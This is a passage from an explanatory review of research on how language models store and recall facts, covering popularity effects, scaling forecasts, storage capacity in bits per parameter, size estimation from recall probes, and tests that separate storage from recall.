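*When Not to Trust Language Models* tests how well page views work as a measure of popularity, in place of document counts. Older question collections were poorly suited to this because most of their questions are about popular subjects, so the researchers built a new one, PopQA, from facts in Wikidata. It has 14,282 questions about 16 relations, such as a person's occupation, a film's director or a country's capital. All questions about a relation have the same wording, for example "In what city was … born?", so two of them can differ in little besides the popularity of their subjects.

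The researchers tested ten models without search. The best, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25%. These totals depend on the mix of subjects, and the sampling favoured popular ones. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether a model answered correctly is more informative. It was about 0.1 for the GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters and about 0.4 for GPT-3. Popularity matters more for larger models because a small model gets most questions wrong whatever the subject, while a larger one first picks up the facts about popular subjects.

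On the 4,000 least popular questions, a little over a quarter of the test, size made almost no difference:

| Model | Parameters | Correct on the 4,000 least popular questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 6 billion | 15% |
| GPT-Neo | 20 billion | 16% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | about 175 billion | 19% |

Some of these correct answers are guesses. PopQA asks which country various places are in, and the spelling of a Polish village's name can reveal the answer, much as Conti's name pointed to Italy. On these questions, accuracy was high and did not rise with popularity. When a relation has few possible answers, models also tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for the colour of something. Questions about occupations, authors and directors are harder to guess. Accuracy on them was lower, and for the larger models it depended heavily on popularity. If accuracy does not rise with popularity,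 then, a question may not be testing memory.

The PopQA team also tested their models on an older collection, EntityQuestions, which has the same problem. Some of its questions ask for the capital of an obscure place whose name contains the answer, such as the canton of Marseille-Belsunce, whose capital is Marseille. Accuracy on capitals was therefore high for the least popular places, lower for those in the middle and high again for the most popular. Apart from such cases, larger models again improved mainly on popular subjects.

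Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built EntityQuestions to test search systems. The dataset covers 24 relations, with up to 1,000 facts for each, and measures popularity by links within Wikipedia. They found that a search system trained on examples to match questions with passages did well on the most common names and much worse on rarer ones, as language models do. For questions about someone's birthplace, it put a passage with the answer among its top 20 results only 25.4% of the time, against 75.3% for a plain keyword search.

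A subject's popularity can help decide when a model should search for an answer instead of relying on memory. When the PopQA team gave GPT-3 a paragraph found by a search system, this corrected its answer on 17% of the questions but made it replace a correct answer with a wrong one on another 10%. For example, GPT-3 alone correctly named Sanjay Leela Bhansali as the director of the film *Black*, but it named Noel Black after the search returned a page about that director. The team therefore set a popularity threshold for each relation, such as "director", and searched only for subjects below it. The best version of this method answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 percentage points more than any method that treated all questions alike.

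### Other early tests of popularity

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, asked 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general subjects. They measured a subject's popularity by traffic, such as votes or views, where they had the figures, and otherwise by density, the number of facts or works listed for it. They ranked the subjects by popularity and split them into a head, a torso and a tail, each with a third of the total popularity. For films on IMDb, the head has 767 titles and the tail has 7.5 million, or 99.94% of all titles. The split is less extreme when measured by density, with about 83% of general subjects in the tail.

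GPT-4 correctly answered 40.3% of the questions about the head, 33.4% about the torso and 19.0% about the tail. Part of the drop may be due to caution, because the model was instructed to reply "unsure" when it lacked confidence. The figures imply that it declined to answer about 36% of the questions about the head and 65% of those about the tail. The pattern varied by topic. On films, accuracy was 59.3% for the head, 55.0% for the torso and 10.9% for the tail, while on books GPT-4 did slightly better on the torso than on the head.

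Sun and colleagues also checked whether the popularity of the *relation* matters, for example whether models do better on birthplaces than on an attribute the database rarely lists. They found no consistent effect. They suggest this is partly because databases tend to record unusual attributes only for popular subjects, about whom there is plenty of text.

In all these tests, some facts about obscure subjects may have been missing from the training text altogether. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) made this less likely by using only facts whose answer appears in the subject's own Wikipedia article. It tested 31 models, with half the subjects drawn from the most viewed quarter and half from the least viewed quarter. The models still did much better on the most viewed subjects. They did well on questions about countries and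 badly on dates and numbers. Topic made less difference than popularity or the type of fact.

### Popularity and newer models

Developers have long since replaced the models in these tests, but the gap remains. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, measured it differently. They told the model to list every fact it could about a subject, rather than asking about particular facts. They then compared the list with reference facts, about 110 per subject on average, taken from Wikipedia and web search results. They define recall as the share of reference facts that the list covers.

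Their measure of popularity is the number of statements about a subject in Wikidata. By this measure 62% of their subjects fall into the lowest band, 33% into the middle one and 5% into the highest. They tested three models on 200 subjects from each band, and these are the shares of reference facts that the models gave:

| Model | Fewer than 20 statements | 20 to 49 statements | 50 or more statements |
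|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

Each figure comes from a sample of about 1,000 facts, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The jump in the highest band is too large to be chance for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Llama 4 Scout resembles the small models on PopQA because it recalls so little that a fact's popularity makes little difference to its score.

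The statements GPT-5.4 made were about equally reliable in all three popularity bands. The sources supported 75.7% of its statements about the least popular subjects and 79.2% of those about the most popular. The main difference was that it gave less information about obscure subjects.

These percentages are not comparable with scores on PopQA or SimpleQA Verified, because a model may leave out a fact that it would give if asked directly. The instructions also affect the size of the gap. They told the models that there might be 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject but only 5 or 10 for a less popular one, which invites shorter lists for obscure subjects. But even the lowest band contains only subjects with at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters, so the test leaves out truly obscure subjects. Including them would probably widen the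 gap.

### Which measure predicts best

For questions about places, bridges, universities, journals and similar subjects, Li measured how closely two measures of attention to a subject correlated with the share of models that answered correctly. The correlation was 0.50 for the number of languages in which Wikipedia has an article on the subject, across 557 questions. It was 0.77 for views of the English article, which Li had for 78 of the questions. Squaring these correlations shows that language editions account for about 25% of the variation and page views for about 60%.

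With only 78 questions, the 95% interval for the higher correlation runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.85, well above 0.50. But the smaller set might happen to contain a wider range of subjects, which alone would raise the correlation. A regression that included both measures is better evidence. It found that the number of language editions added nothing once page views were known. Li suggests that page views reflect how much people write about a subject in English, which makes up much of the training text, whereas language editions reflect how widely Wikipedia's volunteers have covered it.

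Li's 0.77 isn't directly comparable with GPT-3's correlation of about 0.4 on PopQA, so the difference doesn't show that popularity matters twice as much now. The PopQA figure is based on whether a single model got each question right, which involves a lot of luck. Li averages over many models, so most of the luck cancels out.

Even the better measure describes the subject rather than the fact. Li compared questions that ask for a subject's name with questions that ask for a year, such as the year of its founding:

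| Wikipedia language editions | Questions | Names: average share of models correct | Years: average share of models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6 to 15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% |

The gap grows from 4 points for obscure subjects to over 25 for prominent ones. Thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge, and all help a model learn its name, but only a few give the year it opened. The last row has just 39 questions, so the apparent drop in accuracy on years may be noise. The widening gap, however, fits Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models struggle to recall a fact when few documents mention the subject and answer together, even if many mention the subject.

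There were also large differences between kinds of subject. These are the differences between the actual share of models that knew the founding or opening year and the share one would expect from the number of language editions:

| Kind of subject | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Academic journals | +20 |
| Universities | +12 |
| Museums | −10 |
| Sports clubs | −14 |
| Bridges | −22 |
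| Towns and other places | −31 |

Li explains the pattern using journals and places as examples, saying that citations spread a journal's name and dates across the web, while a town's founding date appears in one section of one article. The explanation is plausible, but Li did not count the documents. Some of the differences might also shrink if the expected shares came from page views instead of language editions, which are the weaker measure.

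Li concludes that what matters is "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state a particular fact and connect it to the right name. This is the ideal fourth number from the Dante example. Gu and colleagues come closest to counting it, but only for small models and up to 100 documents per question.

### Would rare facts need a quintillion parameters?

In 2022 it seemed that larger models would never answer many questions about rarely mentioned facts. Kandpal and colleagues plotted the accuracy of the BLOOM models against the logarithm of their size, using questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The points lay nearly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit). By extending the line, they estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of people,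 or of a strong system trained for the task. That is over five million times the size of BLOOM-176B.

Such forecasts are very sensitive to the slope of the line. If a model with N parameters is g points short of the target, and accuracy rises by b points for every tenfold increase in size, the required size is N × 10^(g/b). A model that is 35 points short would have to grow by a factor of 10⁷ if accuracy rises by 5 points per tenfold increase, but only by a factor of 10⁵ if it rises by 7. The paper gives the required size as one quintillion parameters in its detailed analysis and one quadrillion (10¹⁵) in its introduction, and its other combinations of models and questions lead to different sizes.

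On questions of similar obscurity, accuracy may also follow an S-curve rather than a straight line as models grow. Li tested 93 public models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters on questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across all levels combined, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line, by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Within a single level, it stayed almost flat while the models were too small, then rose steeply, and flattened again once they answered nearly every question correctly. At the third level, models with under a billion parameters got almost nothing right, while the largest got up to 97% right. A line fitted only to the small models would have greatly underestimated the accuracy of the larger ones.

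The S-shape is partly a product of the design, because Li assigned questions to levels by which of six models of increasing size could answer them. But an S-shaped curve would also explain the PopQA result. If the 4,000 least popular questions were still on the flat part of their curve in 2022, we would expect a roughly thirtyfold increase in model size to bring only a small gain, like the 4 points observed, and we could infer little from that about larger models.

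Later models have done well on obscure facts with a tiny fraction of the predicted 10¹⁸ parameters. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified. Google doesn't disclose the model's size, but 10¹⁸ is about 600,000 times the 1.6 trillion parameters of the largest public model in Li's calibration. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters. That estimate is based on the model's score on the same kind of questions, so it isn't independent evidence, but even its upper end would have to be more than 60,000 times too low for the forecast to be right.

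The comparison is inexact because SimpleQA's questions are not sorted by relevant document count, and some may be better documented than the rare questions of 2022, since each had sources on at least two websites. Even so, the estimate that models would need 10¹⁸ parameters was almost certainly much too high. *When Not to Trust Language Models* was also too pessimistic in projecting that models of a practical size would recall few long-tail facts.

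Both papers were right that larger models learn popular facts first and that each further step towards more obscure facts takes a large increase in size. At the most obscure of the seven levels in Li's tests, the typical model still gets only about 8% of the questions right and the best ones 22 to 28%, and some of those answers are lucky guesses.

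## How facts are stored in a model, and how many fit

Larger models answer more questions about obscure facts, partly because they have room to store more. But experiments with invented facts suggest that whether a model learns a fact also depends heavily on how often the training text states it, and in how many different ways.

### How training writes a fact into the parameters

During pretraining, a model given the text "Dante was born in" assigns some probability p to the actual next token, "Florence". Its prediction error is log₂(1/p), measured in bits. The error is 1 bit if p is one half, about 10 bits if p is one in a thousand, and zero if p is one. The training algorithm then calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the error, and moves it slightly that way. After this step the model gives "Florence" a slightly higher probability. A single step usually stores very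 little, but the changes add up if hundreds of passages connect Dante with Florence.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that the probability a model assigns to a fact rises when it trains on a passage stating the fact, then partly falls back as it trains on other text. Larger models gain more from each passage, but a model gains no more from a passage late in pretraining than it did earlier. Chang and colleagues suggest that models fail on unpopular facts because the mentions come too far apart. If the gap between mentions exceeds what they call the learnability threshold, the model forgets each mention before the next one can build on it.

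A birth date shows how sharp such a threshold could be. A century has about 36,525 days, so a model that has learned only the century of someone's birth starts with an error of log₂(36,525), or 15.2 bits. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each mention of the date reduces the error by 1 bit and that the model loses half of its gain so far with every million documents. If the mentions come t million documents apart, the gain just after a mention levels off at 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵗ) bits. With one mention per million documents, that is 2 bits, and the model gives the right date a probability of about 1 in 9,000. With ten mentions per million documents, the gain is 14.9 bits and the probability is about 86%. Real forgetting may not follow a fixed half-life, but as long as the model keeps forgetting, thinly spread mentions will never produce a large gain.

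### Where the facts sit

Most current language models are transformers, which are built from two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, for example from "Dante" to the end of "Dante was born in". Feed-forward layers work on each token separately, and many researchers think they hold most of the facts.

At each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, x. A standard feed-forward layer computes

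output = σ(k₁·x) v₁ + σ(k₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(kₘ·x) vₘ

where the model's parameters make up the vectors k and v. The product kᵢ·x measures how well x matches the "key" kᵢ, and the function σ turns poor matches into roughly zero. When x matches a key well, the layer adds the corresponding "value" vᵢ to its output. If a key responds to Dante, for instance, its value can push the model towards "Florence".

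*How do language models learn facts?* summarises earlier work on how a model uses this store to complete a sentence about a person:

1. An early attention layer gathers the tokens of the name at the last of them, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" become one vector.
2. The feed-forward layers match this vector against their keys and add what they hold about the person.
3. A late attention layer picks out the detail that the sentence asks for, such as the birthplace rather than the occupation, and passes it to the point where the model predicts the next token.

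Other researchers, whom Li cites, have traced individual facts to particular parts of the feed-forward layers and edited them there.

It is less clear that facts are stored only in feed-forward layers. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained some models without these layers. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, these models stored as much per parameter as ordinary ones. When each appeared 100 times, they stored less than two thirds as much. Attention layers can therefore store facts, though they seem to need more repetition. The experiment doesn't show where ordinary models store facts, because the models it tested had no feed-forward layers to store them in.

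Allen-Zhu and Li's other evidence comes from ordinary models that stored nearly as many facts as they could hold. If each of a model's L layers held its own share of the facts, removing the last layer should erase about 1/L of them. They report that it can erase far more, although they give no figures, and they compare the model to a safe with combination locks. Individual facts may well depend on several layers at once, even if editing one layer is enough to change them.

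### One biography or five

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models reproduce more training text word for word when they are larger, when the text is duplicated more often, and when the prompt contains more of it. Repetition helps a model recite text, but to answer questions it also seems to need variety in its training text.

The clearest evidence comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, using about 50 wordings for each sentence.

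They pretrained a small model from scratch on the biographies alone, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The model could therefore learn the format of the questions from the first half, but had to recall the answers about the second half from the biographies. The training settings stayed the same while the biographies varied:

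| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences always in the same order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, with the sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with the sentences in random order | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the start of a detail, it predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. More parameters and more repetition did not help. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, still failed on nearly all the questions.

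To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the six details from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier could name the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer appeared in the text, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta". That is enough to recite the biography, but it doesn't help with a question about Anya's employer that mentions neither the birth date nor the university. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right from the first point tested, before any of the details had appeared, so the model had linked the employer to the person's name.

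The birth date is a partial exception in the first row, with 33% correct, because the sentence giving it always came straight after the person's name. This order probably makes birth dates easier to recall than they would be from real text about a person, which can mention the date anywhere.

Few obscure people have five varied biographies, but a model can recall more about them if it has read varied biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 invented people, the "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies hadn't changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. When a language model had written the biographies in a more natural style, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the extra text had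 to be similar in form. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach details to names, and then did the same for everyone else. Models trained on the web read about many real celebrities, so they probably recall facts about people with a single biography better than the 9.7% suggests.

Pretraining the model on half the questions together with the biographies also helped. It then answered 86.6% of the other questions correctly, with only one biography per person.

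Varying the wording does not help a model recall a name from a detail if the detail always comes after the name. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave models the details from the same kind of biography and asked for the person's full name. After ordinary training, the models got 0.0% right. Adding a copy of each biography to the training data with the word order reversed but names kept intact raised this to 99.0%. Even then, the models could not name anyone from a birth date alone.

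### Three stages of learning

*How do language models learn facts?* follows a 44-million-parameter model through training on similar biographies. Tested on wordings that it had not seen for the person in question, the model went through three stages:

1. The model quickly learned general patterns, such as how common each birthplace is.
2. Its performance then stayed flat. It guessed as well as anyone could without knowing anything about the individuals.
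3. Finally it began to link particular people to their details.

The length of the flat stage was nearly proportional to the number of people. During this stage, the model's attention layers learned to focus on the person's name when predicting a detail. When the researchers gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, the flat stage disappeared.

It also became shorter if some people came up much more often than others. The model could learn from the frequent people to look at names, and then apply this to the rest, which may partly explain why the celebrities were so useful. But an uneven mix slows the third stage, because the rarest people come up less often. Training on a small group of people first and switching to everyone later gave better results.

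Within a few hundred steps of training on new people after pretraining, the model lost much of what it had learned about the old ones and had picked up very little about the new. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention layers showed the same losses. This suggests that learning the new facts damaged the old ones in the feed-forward layers, and it is some of the better evidence that facts are mostly stored there.

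### Bits per parameter

With invented people, we can also measure how much a model can hold, since we know exactly how much information there is to learn. Choosing one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. In the biographies, a birth date is one of 67,200 (16.0 bits), a birth city one of 200 (7.6 bits) and an employer one of 263 (8.0 bits). The university, field of study and pronoun bring the total to 47.6 bits per person. The city of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. If a trained model still has an error of 5 bits on a person's details, it has stored the other 42.6.

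In the 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million such people. When each fact came up 1,000 times in training, the models' maximum storage was about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their shape, and never above 2.3. If the facts needed less than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned them almost perfectly. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

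With 100 mentions of each fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. It also depended on what else the model was reading. In some runs, the biographies made up only an eighth of the training text:

| The other seven eighths of the text | Mentions of each useful fact | Approximate bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None (biographies only) | 1,000 | 2 |
| None (biographies only) | 100 | 1 |
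| 100 million other people, most of whom never come up | 100 | 0.05 |
| The same | 300 | 0.3 |
| The same | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| The same, with a special token before each useful biography | 100 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 other people, repeated very often | 100 | 1 |

Facts that were rarely repeated did enormous harm, even though the model learned almost none of them, while frequently repeated facts did no harm. Real web text contains plenty of both. The special token works like a site name at the top of each Wikipedia page, which would let the model learn that text from Wikipedia is worth remembering.

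Allen-Zhu and Li count only the bits in the facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) avoided the distinction between facts and wording by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and so carried 11 bits, making 704 bits per string. As they added strings, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters, for example, held about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

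The two estimates are closer than they look, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn the sentences around the facts, which probably used up some of their capacity. Neither estimate depends much on how precisely a computer stores each parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised Morris and colleagues' estimate only from 3.51 to 3.83, and Allen-Zhu and Li could cut storage to 8 bits after training without losing facts, though not to 4.

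### The birthdays of eight billion people

Storing the birth dates of 8 billion people would take about 121 billion bits, at 15.2 bits per date. At 2 bits per parameter, a model would need about 61 billion parameters to hold them all.

This leaves out the cost of storing the names. In the invented biographies, with 100,000 people and 160 million possible names, a name cost about 10.6 bits. A similar cost per real person would bring the total to roughly 100 billion parameters. (Many real people share a name, so a question would also need some other detail to identify the person.)

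The largest public model that Li used for calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters, 26 times the 61 billion needed for the dates alone. So a lack of space alone cannot explain why models can't recall the birth dates of obscure people. Most of these dates are probably not in the training text, and many of the others may appear only once or twice. At the rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for 100 mentions, the same dates would take 121 billion parameters. At 0.05 bits per parameter, the lowest rate in the table, they would take 2.4 trillion, more than that model has.

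*Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (He, Wang and Wang, 2024) came close to testing this with real facts by training existing models directly on 46 million facts from Wikidata. The facts involve 10.5 million different subjects and answers, so picking out one answer takes at most about 23 bits, and storing all the facts takes about a billion bits, or half a billion parameters at 2 bits each. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters had some 25 times that many, although it also had to retain what it had learned in earlier training. By the end of training on the Wikidata facts, it scored 81.6% on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. T5-Large, which has 770 million parameters and so had little capacity to spare, scored 63.1%.

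All the models did worse on subjects and relations that are rare in Wikidata, even though the list contained each fact only once and training returned more often to facts that were hard for the model. Training on other facts about the same subject therefore seems to help a model learn a fact, just as training on rewordings of that fact does.

Space still matters, because a model has to store facts in the same limited capacity as everything else it learns from its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one part in 2,000. Training reduces the total error over all the text. Learning a birth date that appears once can reduce that total by at most about 15 bits, while learning one that appears a million times can reduce it by 15 million. Common facts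 therefore tend to take up the available space, and a larger model has more left over for rarer ones.

### Estimating a model's size from the facts it recalls

If facts take up space, the number of facts that a model recalls gives some indication of its size. Li designed *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it. "Incompressible" means that the answer can't be worked out from other facts, so the model has to store it.

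The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Li first had GPT-5 write questions, but about 82% of them landed in the two easiest tiers, no matter how obscure the facts Li asked for, because a model can't write good questions about facts it doesn't know. In the final test, GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, 557 come from Wikidata, 345 are about computer scientists, and Li added the other 97 by hand or from other sources. The questions about computer scientists ask for the person's field and for one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them. Naming only the field earns half a point, because it is easy to guess.

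Li dropped 89 questions with ambiguous names or other faults. A model's score is the average of its percentages in the seven tiers. Li's published estimates imply that the nearly straight line for the 93 public models is roughly:

score (%) = 24 + 16 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

The line fits well, with an R² of 0.91, but its slope of 16 points per tenfold increase in size largely reflects Li's choice of reference models for sorting the questions into tiers. The five reference models of known size run from 0.5 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so each is on average 6.7 times as large as the one before. If each step up in size lets a model answer one more tier, worth a seventh of the score, a tenfold increase should add about 17 points. Dozens of other models, from 19 developers in all, lie close to the same line, which is more informative than the slope.

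Some of these are mixture-of-experts models, which split their feed-forward layers into many parallel experts and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active, and they are far fewer than the model's total. Among 41 of these models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This makes sense if different experts hold different facts, since a fact takes up space even when the model isn't using it. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same pattern with invented biographies. An ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as many facts per parameter as a model with 32 experts per layer, which used just 8.8% of its parameters on each token.

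The line can also be used to estimate an undisclosed model's size from its score. Li gives a 90% band that extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters means somewhere between about 300 billion and 3.2 trillion. The band is this wide because the score rises slowly with model size, so a difference of only 8 points changes the estimate about threefold. When Li left out each public model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two, but some were far off. Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, was estimated at 18 billion, and Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion. Above 1 trillion parameters, the line is based on only two models.

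A model that declines to answer also looks smaller than it is. Li estimates 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, and attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than to a smaller model.

An earlier version of the test subtracted points for wrong answers. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the scoring did not work as the paper described, and that the estimates for leading models depended heavily on the size of the penalty. Li then removed the penalty. Changing it hardly affects how well the line fits the public models, but can double or triple the estimates for some developers' models.

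## Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model can answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its parameters. Calderon and colleagues give the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis. A model that gets this wrong may have stored nothing about the gig, or it may have stored the fact in a way that only some questions bring out, so that it correctly names the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played. A single wrong answer does not show which is the case. Storing missing facts requires a larger model or more training text, whereas better post-training, or some thinking before the answer, may be enough to bring out stored ones.

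### Separate tests for storage and recall

Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to separate the two cases. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts from the opening paragraphs of articles, wrote the questions and used web search to discard any with more than one right answer. The researchers then checked the most suspicious cases by hand.

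One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. These are its ten questions:

- Two test whether the model has stored the fact. Both start with the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which stops just before Paterson's name. In one, the model completes the sentence. In the other, a question about the bassist's name replaces the unfinished sentence, because a model with post-training may continue a sentence in some other sensible way.
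- Four are plain questions without the passage. Two are *direct*, meaning that they follow the order of the article and ask for the bassist. The other two are *reverse* questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band. Each kind comes in a wording close to the article's and in a more conversational one.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the plain questions.

Each model answered every question eight times. If c answers were right and i were wrong, its grade was c/(c + i), and it passed with a grade above 0.5. Refusals and partly right answers counted neither for nor against it. A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of the two questions with the passage, without thinking. It is *known* if the model passes all four plain questions, which the researchers tested both with and without thinking. Each fact then falls into one of five profiles:

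1. Encoding failure: the model has not encoded the fact and does not know it.
2. Recall failure: the model has encoded the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
3. Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and knows it without thinking.
4. Recall with thinking: the model has encoded the fact but knows it only with thinking.
5. Inference without encoding: the model has not encoded the fact, but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by working it out or guessing.

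### What the models stored and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI. These are the percentages of facts in each profile for six of them:

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
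| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these failures fell to 11% and 12%. Gemini 3 Pro's remaining recall failures outnumber its encoding failures by about seven to one.

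Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because passing one question out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. If a model passed each plain question 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 72% of the time. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9%, both reverse questions for 74.0% and all four for about 65%. It therefore failed at least one question in each direction on only about 8%, so it could recall most of its "unknown" facts in one direction. Still, it failed at least one direct question on 17% of the facts it had encoded, so the definitions do not explain the whole gap.

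Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Some rise in recall failures was almost inevitable, because a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored. Direct recall rose from 6% to 47% of encoded facts, so larger models both store more facts and recall a greater share of them.

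For the strongest models, popularity affects recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth, a difference of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones, a difference of 21 points. Overall, it encoded and directly recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it had recalled rare facts as reliably as popular ones, this gap would have been about 4 points instead of 24. Small models such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma also encode a much smaller share of rare facts than of popular ones, which fits earlier studies that attributed poor scores on obscure subjects to a lack of memorisation.

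Models designed for thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking therefore seems to work mainly by helping a model recall facts it has already stored. It added 20 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts and 11 points to its recall of popular ones. This narrowed the gap, but the popular facts had less room for improvement. Thinking recovered about 73% of the popular facts that the model had failed to recall without it, and about 55% of the rare ones.

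### Could the passage give the answer away?

These conclusions depend on the encoding test, which a good model may pass by inferring the answer from the passage without having stored it. For instance, the opening of the Love and Money article gives the band's city, the year it formed and the names of the other members.

Calderon and colleagues reply that they had Gemini 2.5 Pro reject facts that a reader could guess from the passage, and that the smallest Gemma model, given the same passages, completed only 14% of the facts. When they raised the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.99, the leading models were still credited with encoding nearly all the facts. Thinking also rarely helped models answer the plain questions correctly when they had not encoded the fact.

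None of these replies settles the matter. A small model is worse at using hints as well as at storing facts. A high pass mark rules out lucky guesses but not confident inferences, and the plain questions leave out the passage that might help. A firmer test would use passages about events after the model's training, which it could answer questions about only by inference. But inference would have to supply the answers for about a quarter of the facts to explain the results for Gemini 3 Pro, and many of those facts are as hard to guess as Paterson's name, so it probably accounts for some of the gap but not most of it.

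Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested the same objection with a much smaller hint. They asked 16 public models trivia questions, started each reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. For answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of a model's errors. Starting with a random token made accuracy worse.

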